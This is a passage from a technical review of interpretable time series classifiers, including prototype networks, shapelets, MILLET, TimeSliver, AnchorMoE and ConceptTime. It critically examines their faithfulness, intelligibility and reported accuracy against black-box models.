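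Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to hope that a simple model can be accurate. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose accuracy is within some margin of the best. If this set contains many different models, Rudin argues, at least one of them is probably simple. ECG classifiers may well have a large Rashomon set, since for each diagnosis, Arends and colleagues' networks gave quite different maps. But those networks all had the same architecture, and a large set of accurate convolutional networks doesn't guarantee that a short list of rules would do as well.

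How well a simple model works depends heavily on its input. Suppose the class depends on the strength of one frequency, and the wave can start at any point in its cycle. A decision tree that tests raw values one at a time would probably need very many branches. A tree that receives the strength of that frequency as input needs only one test. An accurate interpretable model therefore exists, but building it requires knowing which property to compute. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take considerable expertise and computation, and considers the effort worthwhile when the stakes are high.

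The evidence from interpretable neural networks is encouraging but mixed. Rudin reports that prototype networks, which compare an input with learned examples, are approximately as accurate as the image networks they are based on. *This Looks Like That* (2018), which introduced a well-known network of this kind, reports "some accuracy gap" between it and the best image classifiers. These findings are compatible, but a hospital choosing a classifier needs the comparison with the best ones. For raw signals, *ProtoEEGNet* (2023) reports a prototype network that rivals a leading detector of epileptic discharges. Barnett and colleagues, who include Rudin, report that their EEG network beat its black-box counterpart, but they initialized it with the black box's learned weights, so building it still required training a black box.

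These results show that interpretability doesn't always reduce accuracy on raw signals, but they aren't enough to show that it usually doesn't. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen ask what to do if post-hoc explanations don't work and interpretable models don't scale, and Rudin's argument doesn't cover that case. Rudin does propose a rule that would help, under which organizations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A stricter version would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. The reporting rule seems right for time series, because it replaces a general argument about accuracy with a measurement.

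### Faithful but unintelligible

Even an interpretable network that loses no accuracy may not be understandable. A typical prototype network computes the score for class $k$ as

$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\; \text{sim}\big(e(x),\, p_j\big)$$

where $e$ is a deep network that turns the series into a list of numbers, $p_j$ is the corresponding list for prototype $j$, and $w_{kj}$ is the weight of that prototype for the class. The explanation "this EEG resembles that seizure" is faithful by construction, because the similarity really does enter the score. Barnett and colleagues therefore claim "perfect fidelity" for their explanations.

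But their network measures similarity between lists of 1,275 numbers that a deep network produces. It might count two EEGs as similar because of their wave shape, frequency or electrical interference, and the formula doesn't show which. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues call this a semantic gap between similarity inside the network and similarity in the input (*This Looks Like That... Does it?*, 2021). They found that artifacts from image compression could make a prototype network's explanations misleading.

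In an extreme example, *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) built a network that classifies bird species with 85% accuracy by comparing photographs of birds with parts of cars. Its explanations are faithful, since the scores do come from those comparisons, but a person learns almost nothing from them about why a bird belongs to a given species. Accuracy and faithfulness together therefore don't guarantee intelligibility. Baniecki and Biecek chose the car prototypes deliberately, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces such networks.

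Naming a model's variables doesn't guarantee that people can understand its decisions. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named properties, such as the color of a bird's wing, and then classifies the image from those properties. In a study for *Clarity* (2026), people saw up to 70 of these properties, marked as evidence for or against the predicted class, and judged whether the model was correct. The evidence from the more flexible models was often so noisy and mixed that the classification seemed arbitrary. *MonoQPM* (2026) observes that researchers often apply further post-hoc analysis to inherently interpretable networks to understand them thoroughly.

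Faithfulness and intelligibility therefore need separate tests. An analyst can test faithfulness by checking whether the explanation contains the quantities the model uses. Testing intelligibility requires people to use the explanation to predict how the model will classify a new series.

### Structural and semantic opacity

De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related distinction for time series. A model is structurally opaque if people don't know how it computes its output. It is semantically opaque if its variables mean nothing to the experts who have to use it. Methods that examine a network's internal computation, such as activation patching, mainly address structural opacity. Suppose a model updates its internal state by the rule

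$$z_{t+1} = A z_t$$

The computation is a matrix multiplication, so its structure is clear. But if nobody knows what the numbers in $z_t$ stand for, an engineer can't say why the model predicts a breakdown.

The main example is an engineer who monitors a machine's temperature. The engineer thinks in terms of overheating (the temperature is above a critical threshold), thermal stress (the accumulated exposure to high temperatures) and degradation (the wear that stress causes). Suppose the threshold is 90 °C and the last four readings are 85, 92, 95 and 88. The machine isn't overheating now, but if stress is the total number of degrees above the threshold, it has reached 2 + 5 = 7. An attribution map might correctly mark the second and third readings, but it would not show whether the model added up the excess heat or reacted only to the peak of 95. A model with a variable for stress could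 show this directly.

De Felice and colleagues conclude that predictions should be based on such concepts, a requirement they call semantic alignment. Prototype networks don't meet this requirement because they don't show which properties make two series similar. Decompositions into trends and recurring shapes come closer, but their components don't necessarily match the concepts experts use.

They grant that post-hoc methods can suggest hypotheses and help find shortcuts, but say these methods can't guarantee that a model uses the patterns they extract. They cite the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues and the impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues. The theorem covers only attribution methods that are complete and linear, so it doesn't support a claim about post-hoc methods in general. They also argue that the explanation is a different model from the one that makes the prediction,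 which is true of LIME but not of a gradient or an experiment on the network itself.

### What semantic alignment requires

The definition has one condition for concepts that describe the present and another for concepts that the model carries forward in time. Let $U_t$ and $Z_t$ be the model's variables, and $C^U_t$ and $C^Z_t$ the experts' concepts. Given the measurements up to time $t$, the variables must equal the concepts with certainty:

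$$P(U_t = C^U_t \mid x_{\le t}) = 1, \qquad P(Z_{t+1} = C^Z_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = 1$$

Overheating could be a concept of the first kind and thermal stress one of the second. Both conditions must hold at every time step, so a variable called "stress" must keep the same meaning throughout the recording. De Felice and colleagues warn that alignment could otherwise decay exponentially. If each update had a 99% probability of preserving the meaning, it would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 updates.

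The relations between the concepts must also satisfy constraints that the experts choose, such as "more stress never means less wear". If a dense network connects the concepts, an engineer can read each concept's value but can't see how stress affected the prediction.

For the overheating example, De Felice and colleagues sketch a model with overheating $h$, stress $s$ and degradation $d$:

$$h_t = \mathbb{1}[x_t > \alpha], \quad s_t = \text{TCN}(x_{\le t}), \quad s_{t+1} = g(s_t), \quad d_{t+1} = f(s_t)$$

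A linear formula then combines $h_t$, $s_{t+1}$ and $d_{t+1}$ into a score for failure. They suggest making $g$ non-decreasing, since heat damage is irreversible. That constraint is too weak, because irreversibility requires $g(s) \ge s$. For example, $g(s) = s/2$ is non-decreasing but would halve the stress at every step.

The sketch also doesn't meet the definition if stress is the running total of excess heat, because the next total depends on the next temperature, which the model hasn't seen. Even if the total counts each reading one step late, the update needs the current temperature, and $g$ receives only the current stress. Passing the temperature to $g$ would fix this, and the general design allows such connections. But the example shows how strict the definition is. A learned variable that is right 98% of the time doesn't satisfy it, and the definition includes no measure of how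 close a model comes.

### The cost in labels and knowledge

Ordinary training needs only the series and their classes. Semantic alignment also needs values for the concepts, because the training objective that De Felice and colleagues propose is a weighted sum of penalties for wrong predictions, wrong concept values, and concept values that are wrong after the model has carried the concepts forward. Suppose a factory has 1,000 recordings with 500 time steps each. An ordinary classifier needs 1,000 class labels, but semantic alignment with three concepts at every step also needs 1.5 million concept values. Software can produce some of them by comparing each temperature with a threshold, but measuring wear might mean stopping the machine and opening it.

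De Felice and colleagues suggest labeling only every $n$th time step, having language models propose and label concepts, and using known relations between concepts to reduce the number of labels needed. With a label at every tenth step, the factory would still need 150,000 labels. And if a language model labels stress incorrectly, the classifier may learn a variable named "stress" that represents something else.

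Experts must also know which concepts matter. If vibration causes some failures and the model has no concept for it, forcing every prediction through the three heat concepts will make the model less accurate. One remedy is a residual path, which carries information from the input to the output without using the concepts. But that path can also carry information about the concepts. An engineer who corrects a wrong stress value might see little change in the prediction, because the residual path still supplies the old information. De Felice and colleagues call controlling this leakage in time series an open problem. Their evidence that concept models can match black boxes comes largely from images and text, and their design for time series is still a proposal.

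The design also leaves part of the model opaque. In the overheating example, a TCN estimates the stress. An engineer can't easily see how it does this, but can compare the estimate with a measured value. That comparison is impossible for an internal variable with no meaning outside the network.

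## Interpretable classifiers: how they work and how they perform

Some recent interpretable classifiers are about as accurate as good black-box networks on public time series datasets, while others are several percentage points less accurate. These classifiers use their explanations to compute their predictions, as Rudin recommends. But most of the classifiers still contain a deep network, so a high score at one moment can reflect something that happened much earlier in the recording.

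Most accuracy comparisons use the UCR archive, which has 128 single-channel datasets, or the UEA archive, which has 30 multichannel ones. Each interpretable classifier's designers ran or compiled the comparisons themselves.

### Shapelets

ShapeX uses shapelets, short curves that help to distinguish classes, to explain an existing network. A shapelet classifier makes the prediction from them. It slides each shapelet $s_k$ of length $L$ along the series, records the smallest distance it finds, and combines the distances into a score for each class $c$:

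$$d_k(x) = \min_t \lVert x_{t:t+L} - s_k \rVert, \qquad f_c(x) = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\, d_k(x)$$

A close match gives a small distance, so a negative weight means that a match is evidence for the class. The distances discard position, so they could stay the same if a P wave came after the main spike of a heartbeat instead of before it.

The formula is easy to follow when the last step is a weighted sum, but *INSHAPE* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2026) notes that many methods feed the distances into a neural network or another complex classifier. It also notes that a shapelet learned from a whole dataset may fit an individual series badly. The software always finds a closest stretch, even if that stretch looks nothing like the shapelet.

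Their own method, INSHAPE, chooses stretches of the series itself. It cuts the series wherever its statistical behavior changes, and a first network decides which segments to keep. A second network, InceptionTime, classifies the series after the software has set everything else to zero:

$$f(x) = h\big(x \odot g(x)\big), \qquad g(x) \in \{0, 1\}^T$$

According to Lee and colleagues, INSHAPE consistently beat earlier shapelet methods on all 128 UCR and 30 UEA datasets taken together. They also write that the classification depends only on the selected segments, which isn't quite right, because the gaps are informative too. Suppose the first network learns to drop normal T waves and keep abnormal ones. The second network can then use the gap to identify a normal T wave, even though the explanation doesn't mark it. Since InceptionTime is a deep network, the user learns which segments it received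 but not how it used them.

### Prototypes

Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *ProtoTSNet*, adapted a prototype network from image classification to series with many channels. An encoder turns the series into a latent series $Z$, and the classifier compares every stretch $\tilde Z$ of it with each learned prototype $P_j$:

$$\text{sim}_j(x) = \max_{\tilde Z} \log \frac{\lVert \tilde Z - P_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert \tilde Z - P_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad f_c(x) = \sum_j w_{cj}\, \text{sim}_j(x)$$

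With a negligible $\epsilon$, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6 and a squared distance of 1 gives only 0.7, so close matches dominate the score. During training, the software repeatedly replaces each prototype with the nearest stretch of a training series, so the user can look at a real recording to see what the classifier compares new series with.

The encoder measures the distance, so two stretches can be close without looking alike, as Hoffmann and colleagues found for images. The most similar prototype can also belong to the wrong class. Małkus and colleagues counted how often it belonged to the series' true class when they tested ProtoTSNet on Libras, a dataset of hand movements from Brazilian sign language. The median over the 15 classes was 90%, but one class had 40% and another had 8%. In the last class, the best match usually came from a different movement, so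 "this looks like that" poorly explains how the classifier recognizes that class.

The classifier can also use negative weights, which amount to reasoning like "this is class 1 because it doesn't look like class 2". Penalizing those weights makes the explanations simpler. On Libras, with two prototypes per class, a tenfold increase in the penalty lowered accuracy from 88.3% to 85.2%. With ten prototypes per class and the weaker penalty, accuracy was 90.1%, about five points higher than with two prototypes and the stronger penalty, the version that is easiest to read.

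The prototypes may not narrow down the evidence much either. Małkus and colleagues chose the prototype length by cross-validation, and on 10 of the 30 UEA datasets the chosen length was that of the entire series. The explanation then shows which training recording the new one resembles, but not which part of it. Małkus and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

Prototypes can at least be real recordings. Kuratomi and colleagues warn that synthetic shapelets and prototypes may be even harder to understand, because generating them often requires a complex model.

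### A score for every time step

*Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Cheung et al., 2023) introduced MILLET, which changes only the last part of an existing network. Multiple instance learning handles data in which a label applies to a whole collection of items rather than to individual items. In MILLET, the collection is the series and the items are its time steps.

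An ordinary convolutional classifier computes a list of features $z_t$ for each time step, averages the lists and classifies the average. MILLET classifies each time step first. In the version that Early and colleagues recommend, conjunctive pooling, a separate part of the network also gives each time step an attention weight $a_t$ between 0 and 1. The class score is the average of the products:

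$$f_c(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\, \hat y_{t,c}$$

Suppose a heartbeat has four time steps and the classes are "early" and "normal". Each contribution in the table is a time step's attention weight times its score, divided by 4.

| Time step | Attention | Score for "early" | Contribution to "early" | Score for "normal" | Contribution to "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
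| 2 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.00 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −2 | −0.25 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Total | | | 1.05 | | 0.60 |

The contributions add up exactly to the class scores, and softmax turns scores of 1.05 and 0.60 into a probability of 61% for "early". But a map for "early" alone would mark time step 3 as supporting evidence, although it adds the same amount to both classes and doesn't affect the probability. To see why the classifier chose "early" over "normal", a user needs the differences between the two classes' contributions, which are −0.05, 1.25, 0 and −0.75.

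Without attention, and with a linear classifier, the order of averaging and classifying makes no difference:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (W z_t + b) = W\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_t\Big) + b$$

After training, class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM, applies an ordinary network's class weights to each time step. For the same features and weights, it gives exactly the same scores as the simplest version of MILLET, which builds them into the model. The same scores can therefore count as either a post-hoc explanation or one that is interpretable by design.

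Kuratomi and colleagues' own classifier, CRITS, is another example. It consists of a convolutional layer, a max-pooling layer and a network of ReLU units, and its explanation is the exact weight of every input in the decision. Such a network is linear around each series, so these weights equal the gradient of the raw class score, although Kuratomi and colleagues stress that CRITS doesn't need to calculate gradients. The weights can therefore jump at a kink in the same way.

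### When time steps already contain each other's information

MILLET's contributions add up to the class score, but each one belongs to a feature vector that the network may have computed from a long stretch of the series. The recurrent network described earlier is an extreme case. It stores its first input in a saturated state, which stays at about 0.995 for all 50 time steps. If the class score is the average state, each time step contributes 2% of it. These contributions add up exactly, but 98% of the score is attributed to time steps whose inputs were zero, even though the first input alone determined it.

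Convolutional networks limit how far information can travel, but the limit is often large. In a standard InceptionTime network, six layers with filters of up to 40 time steps allow each score to depend on about 235 time steps. Early and colleagues tested MILLET on artificial web traffic with 1,008 time steps. For the class defined by isolated spikes, the maps marked the regions around the spikes. Early and colleagues present this as insight into the classifier's decisions, but it may also be a sign that the convolutions had spread each spike's information to neighboring time steps.

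They also found that the zeros convolutional layers usually add to pad a series created a false signal, which biased the explanations toward the start and end. Padding with the first and last values instead reduced the bias.

### The dispute about attention

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights can be read directly as an explanation. *Attention is not Explanation* and *Attention is not not Explanation* are two of the papers in this dispute.

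One reason for doubt is that an attention weight controls how much of a time step's evidence enters the score but doesn't show which class, if any, that evidence supports. In the table of four time steps, steps 3 and 4 have the same weight, but one has no effect on the choice between the classes and the other counts strongly against "early".

Attention weights may not be unique. If two heartbeats in a recording have identical features, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same output as 0.1 and 0.9. Kuratomi and colleagues list this among the known problems, along with the fact that an adversarial attack can alter the weights.

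Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSliver*, tested maps made from a transformer's attention weights on artificial series and found them no better than random ones. The maps' areas under the precision–recall curve on four datasets were 0.35, 0.24, 0.23 and 0.08, compared with 0.35, 0.23, 0.22 and 0.08 for random scores. The transformer classified at least 95% of the series correctly on all four datasets, so it had learned the class signal. Weighting the attention by its gradients raised the areas to between 0.54 and 0.67.

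This is good evidence against treating attention weights inside a transformer as measures of importance. It doesn't apply to MILLET's conjunctive pooling, where the explanation is each time step's attention weight multiplied by its class score, and the model sums these products directly.

### Adding up segments

TimeSliver keeps its evidence more local than MILLET does. It cuts the series into short overlapping segments, between 1 and 10 time steps long in the published experiments. A single convolution computes features $Q_{kj}$ for each segment $k$. In parallel, the software sorts the raw values into bins, such as "low" and "high", and records the share $Z_{ki}$ of the segment's values in each bin. The class score is a weighted sum of the products:

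$$f_c(x) = \sum_k \sum_{i,j} w^c_{ij}\, Z_{ki}\, Q_{kj}$$

The inner sum is the exact contribution of segment $k$. It depends only on the segment itself and, on some datasets, on the segment's position in the series.

However, TimeSliver's published maps don't show these contributions. The software separates positive from negative products and divides each kind of product by its largest value in the series. Suppose segment A contributes 0.1 through one product and segment B contributes 10 through another, and both weights are 1. After the division, both segments get a score of 1.

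Pandey and colleagues prove that the scores sum to the class score only if this division is omitted and all the evidence points the same way. Not separating positive from negative products brings the scores closer to the exact contributions, but in their tests it lowered the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.97 to 0.75 on one artificial dataset and from 0.94 to 0.70 on another. The processed scores therefore find the planted signal better but reflect the computation less directly.

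Adding up contributions from separate segments also limits what a classifier can compute. Suppose the class depends on whether two distant bumps in different segments point the same way. Each bump has one contribution when it points up and another when it points down, so there are four in total. Up–up and down–down must both have positive totals, so the four contributions must sum to a positive number. But up–down and down–up must both have negative totals, so the same four contributions must sum to a negative number. No choice of weights can satisfy both conditions. A classifier that mixes information across time can solve this task, but its per-step contributions are harder to interpret.

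Pandey and colleagues tested this kind of interaction on noisy sine waves. They multiplied each value by its mirror image in the other half of the series, and the class depended on the sum of these products. TimeSliver reached a balanced accuracy of 0.76, compared with 0.77 for a convolutional network and 0.68 for a transformer. But for a clean sine wave, the sum is positive mainly when the middle of the series is near a peak or trough, and the noise was weakest in the middle. The values near the middle could therefore account for much of the accuracy.

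Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorMoE*, also add up contributions from segments, which they call patches. A router sends each patch to a few of several small expert networks. The experts produce class scores $\ell_{p,c}$ for the patch and a reliability $s_p$, and the total is

$$f_c(x) = \sum_p \pi_p\, \ell_{p,c}, \qquad \pi_p = \frac{s_p}{\sum_i s_i}$$

An expert's anchor is the average of the patches the router sends to it. During training, a penalty pushes the anchors apart so that the experts specialize in different patterns.

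A patch's contribution is not the same as the effect of removing it, because the weights $\pi_p$ add up to one. For example, two patches with equal reliability and class scores of 4 and 0 contribute 2 and 0 to the total. Removing the second patch raises the total from 2 to 4, because the first then gets all the weight. Each patch's features also include a comparison with the average of all patches, so every contribution depends on the whole series.

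Xie and colleagues point out that a classifier that relies on background noise is a bad classifier, even if its explanations faithfully show that reliance. This applies to all of these designs.

### Concept bottlenecks

*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* presents ConceptTime, which learns its concepts without labels. A forecasting network predicts a mean $\mu_t$ and a variance $\sigma_t^2$ for every next value. For a single channel, the surprise at each time step is

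$$s_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big( \log \sigma_t^2 + \frac{(x_t - \mu_t)^2}{\sigma_t^2} \Big)$$

The software places segment boundaries where the surprise is high. It summarizes each segment by how the values compared with the forecast, and groups the summaries into 8, 16 or 32 clusters, which serve as the concepts. If segment $j$ lies at distance $d_{jm}$ from concept $m$, its weight on that concept is

$$\pi_{jm} = \frac{\exp(-d_{jm}/\tau)}{\sum_{m'} \exp(-d_{jm'}/\tau)}$$

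A final classifier receives only these weights.

With $\tau = 1$, a segment at distances 1 and 2 from two concepts gets weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A segment at distances 11 and 12 gets the same weights, even though it fits neither concept. ConceptTime therefore also reports the distance to the nearest concept. As more noise was added to activity recordings, the AUROC for separating altered from normal inputs by this distance rose from 0.86 to 0.99, while the AUROC using the classifier's confidence stayed near chance.

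Concept models can suffer from leakage, where concept values carry information about the class that the concept's name doesn't convey. If segments from one class typically have a weight of 0.73 on a concept and segments from another class have 0.75, the classifier can tell the classes apart, although a user sees the same concept both times. The paper says ConceptTime is immune because no component that forms the concepts sees the labels. This removes the pressure to encode the class in the concepts. But the exact weights can still be more informative than the concept names, and the researchers chose the number of segments and the type of summary using validation accuracy, which depends on the labels. They could measure the remaining leakage by giving the classifier only the name of the nearest concept and seeing how far its accuracy falls.

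ConceptTime's concepts may also be hard to recognize, because they can group segments that look different but deviate from the forecast in similar ways. In one experiment on activity recognition, accuracy was 87.7% with summaries based on the forecast and 42.7% with summaries of the raw shape, so it depends on properties that people can't easily see in a plot. The final classifier is a two-layer transformer, so how it combines the concepts is also opaque.

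*Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025) proposes concepts with a fixed meaning, written as logical formulas such as "the temperature eventually exceeds 90 °C". The value of a concept is the margin by which its formula holds, and is negative if the formula fails. For readings of 85, 92, 95 and 88 °C, this formula has a value of 5, and "the temperature always stays below 90 °C" has a value of −5. This comes closer to the semantic alignment that De Felice and colleagues want, for concepts that such formulas can express. Ferfoglia and colleagues mention competitive early results, but have only planned the experiments in the paper.

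### Accuracy against black boxes

The table compares each interpretable classifier with the most accurate black box in the same study. The datasets differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the interpretable classifiers against each other.

| Classifier | Data | Result | Best black box in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILLET | Artificial web traffic | 87.4% | 85.0% (same networks, ordinary averaging) |
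| ProtoTSNet | 30 UEA datasets | Average rank 3.90 | 2.73 (ROCKET) |
| TimeSliver | 26 UEA datasets | 75.6% | 74.3% (InceptionTime) |
| AnchorMoE | 18 UEA datasets | 84.7% | 81.9% (MPTSNet) |
| ConceptTime | 10 UEA datasets | 71.8% | 75.4% (TSLANet) |
| ConceptTime | Activity recognition | 88.9% | 97.3% (MiniRocket) |
| ConceptTime | Sleep stages | 78.2% | 85.9% (MiniRocket) |
| ConceptTime | Epileptic seizures | 98.4% | 98.3% (MiniRocket) |

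MILLET's comparison is the most direct, because it uses the same three types of network with and without the new pooling. Early and colleagues report that MILLET didn't reduce accuracy on 85 UCR datasets, and sometimes improved it. But they also added dropout, positional information and a different kind of padding, so the pooling may not be the only reason for these results.

ProtoTSNet trails ROCKET by more than their average ranks suggest. ROCKET passes the series through many random filters and fits a linear classifier to the results. It didn't finish on four datasets, and Małkus and colleagues ranked it last on each. On the other 26, its average rank was about 2.1. It was more accurate than ProtoTSNet on 19 of them, and its average lead over all 26 was 5.7 percentage points. On EigenWorms, which has recordings of nearly 18,000 time steps, ROCKET scored 90.8% and ProtoTSNet 38.9%. Małkus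 and colleagues also tuned two of ProtoTSNet's settings on every dataset, while most of the rivals ran with their authors' settings.

The study's claim that ProtoTSNet is the best of the three interpretable methods it tested is also uncertain. ProtoTSNet had an average rank of 3.90 and the shapelet method had 4.43. That gap of 0.53 is well below the roughly 1.9 needed for the study's statistical test to count two average ranks as different.

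TimeSliver beat InceptionTime by 51 and 25 points on two datasets that have only 15 test recordings each. Those two leads alone add almost 3 points to its lead in a simple average over all 26 datasets. In the same study, SBM, a shapelet classifier, scored 70.5%, and InterpGN, which combines shapelets with a deep network, scored 73.7%. Shapelets alone seem to score about four points below InceptionTime, and adding a black-box network recovers most of that loss.

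AnchorMoE has the most impressive result, ranking first on most of the datasets, but the models it was compared with may not be the strongest available. Several were designed mainly for forecasting, and one of them, FEDformer, classified only 45% of the Cricket series correctly, compared with 99.5% for AnchorMoE. The comparison also omits InceptionTime. AnchorMoE came first on FaceDetection with 69.6%, but Pandey and colleagues list 77.2% for InceptionTime. Xie and colleagues chose AnchorMoE's settings separately for each dataset.

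ConceptTime beat all the other interpretable models in its study, but scored about eight points below MiniRocket, a faster version of ROCKET, on two of the three individual datasets. It did best when labels were scarce. With 1% of the labels for the seizure data, it was 97.9% accurate, compared with 95.4% for the best black box. When labels were scarce, it could still use all the unlabeled training series to form its concepts. Even so, it trailed MiniRocket by 12 points with 1% of the labels for activity recognition.

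### Planted signals and deletion tests

Interpretable classifiers have usually located planted signals better than post-hoc methods. The table shows some of Pandey and colleagues' results, as areas under the precision–recall curve. In FreqSum, the artificial dataset by Turbé and colleagues, the class depends on the sum of two frequencies.

| Method | FreqSum | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
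| Random scores | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| TimeX++ | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| TimeSliver | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

TimeSliver's lead is large, but its maps explain TimeSliver, while the post-hoc maps in the table explain a separate convolutional network. That network may have used less of the planted signal, or used it differently, and faithful maps of it would then score lower. Applying the post-hoc methods to TimeSliver would show whether its lead comes from better maps or from the difference between the models. Pandey and colleagues used published settings for the rival methods where these existed and tuned the rest. It's unclear how much this helped Integrated Gradients, whose result on LowVar has a standard deviation of 0.34.

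TimeSliver's lead nearly disappears on real data. Pandey and colleagues kept only the highest-scored time steps, set the rest to zero and trained new networks on the result. They measured the area under the accuracy curve as the share of kept time steps rose to 20%, so a perfect score would be 20. TimeSliver scored 14.5 on brain recordings and 15.0 on FordA, compared with 14.2 and 14.8 for Integrated Gradients. On animal sounds, TimeSliver scored 11.4 and TimeX++ 11.2.

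The test gave a suspicious result on the brain recordings, where networks trained with TimeSliver's selections averaged 84% accuracy over all shares of kept time steps, but the same four types of network averaged only 73% on intact recordings. Pandey and colleagues think the full recordings contain segments that count against the correct class. Another possibility is that the new networks learned from the positions of the missing points, a known weakness of retraining tests. Those positions could reveal the first network's prediction, and training networks on the positions alone would show how much they reveal.

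AnchorMoE also came first on four artificial datasets, with areas under the precision–recall curve between 0.58 and 0.80. Its lead over the best post-hoc method was 0.23 on one dataset but only 0.07 on another, where Integrated Gradients reached 0.73. The planted signals were continuous stretches, which suits AnchorMoE because it scores whole patches. The competing methods may not all have run correctly. DeepLift and input × gradient have identical results in every row of both evaluations, including the standard deviations. The two methods can coincide in simple networks, but exact agreement on all eleven datasets suggests that the software may have computed the same thing twice.

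Xie and colleagues ran the same keep-and-retrain test on seven real datasets. FIT, a post-hoc method that alters the input, beat AnchorMoE on three and tied with it on a fourth. On a second measure, which compares importance rankings, AnchorMoE had the best result on all seven.

ConceptTime's deletion test ranked segments by how close they were to their nearest concept. A lower area under the accuracy curve is better, and ConceptTime had the lowest on the seizure data, at 0.804. On activity recognition, Gradient SHAP was slightly better, with 0.411 against ConceptTime's 0.418. The post-hoc methods in this test explained the same classifier. But ConceptTime's ranking doesn't depend on the final classifier's output, so the result shows that segments close to a concept tend to matter, but doesn't show that the ranking reflects how the classifier used them.

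### Do the explanations survive retraining?

No one seems to have measured seed agreement for interpretable time series classifiers, as Arends and colleagues did for post-hoc maps. This is a serious gap, because a classifier with a built-in explanation can still rely on different evidence in different training runs. ProtoTSNet adds another source of variation by giving each part of its encoder a random selection of the channels.

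The closest evidence for a classifier comes from *Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework* (2026), which plots the prototypes from several training runs in two dimensions. In every run, the prototypes lay within the clusters of their own classes. But any working prototype classifier should produce such a plot, and the plot doesn't show whether the prototypes represent the same patterns in every run.

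*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports stability figures, but for concepts that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a network after training. Across three autoencoder seeds, matched concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.72. When the researchers kept the concepts fixed and retrained only the component that selects the important ones, the rankings had a correlation of 0.87. The network that predicted patients' deaths did not change, so these figures measure the stability of the explainer.

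MILLET would be an easy place to start measuring agreement between seeds, because Early and colleagues already train five networks from different starting weights for every dataset and average their outputs. Correlating the networks' contributions before averaging them would measure this agreement without further training.
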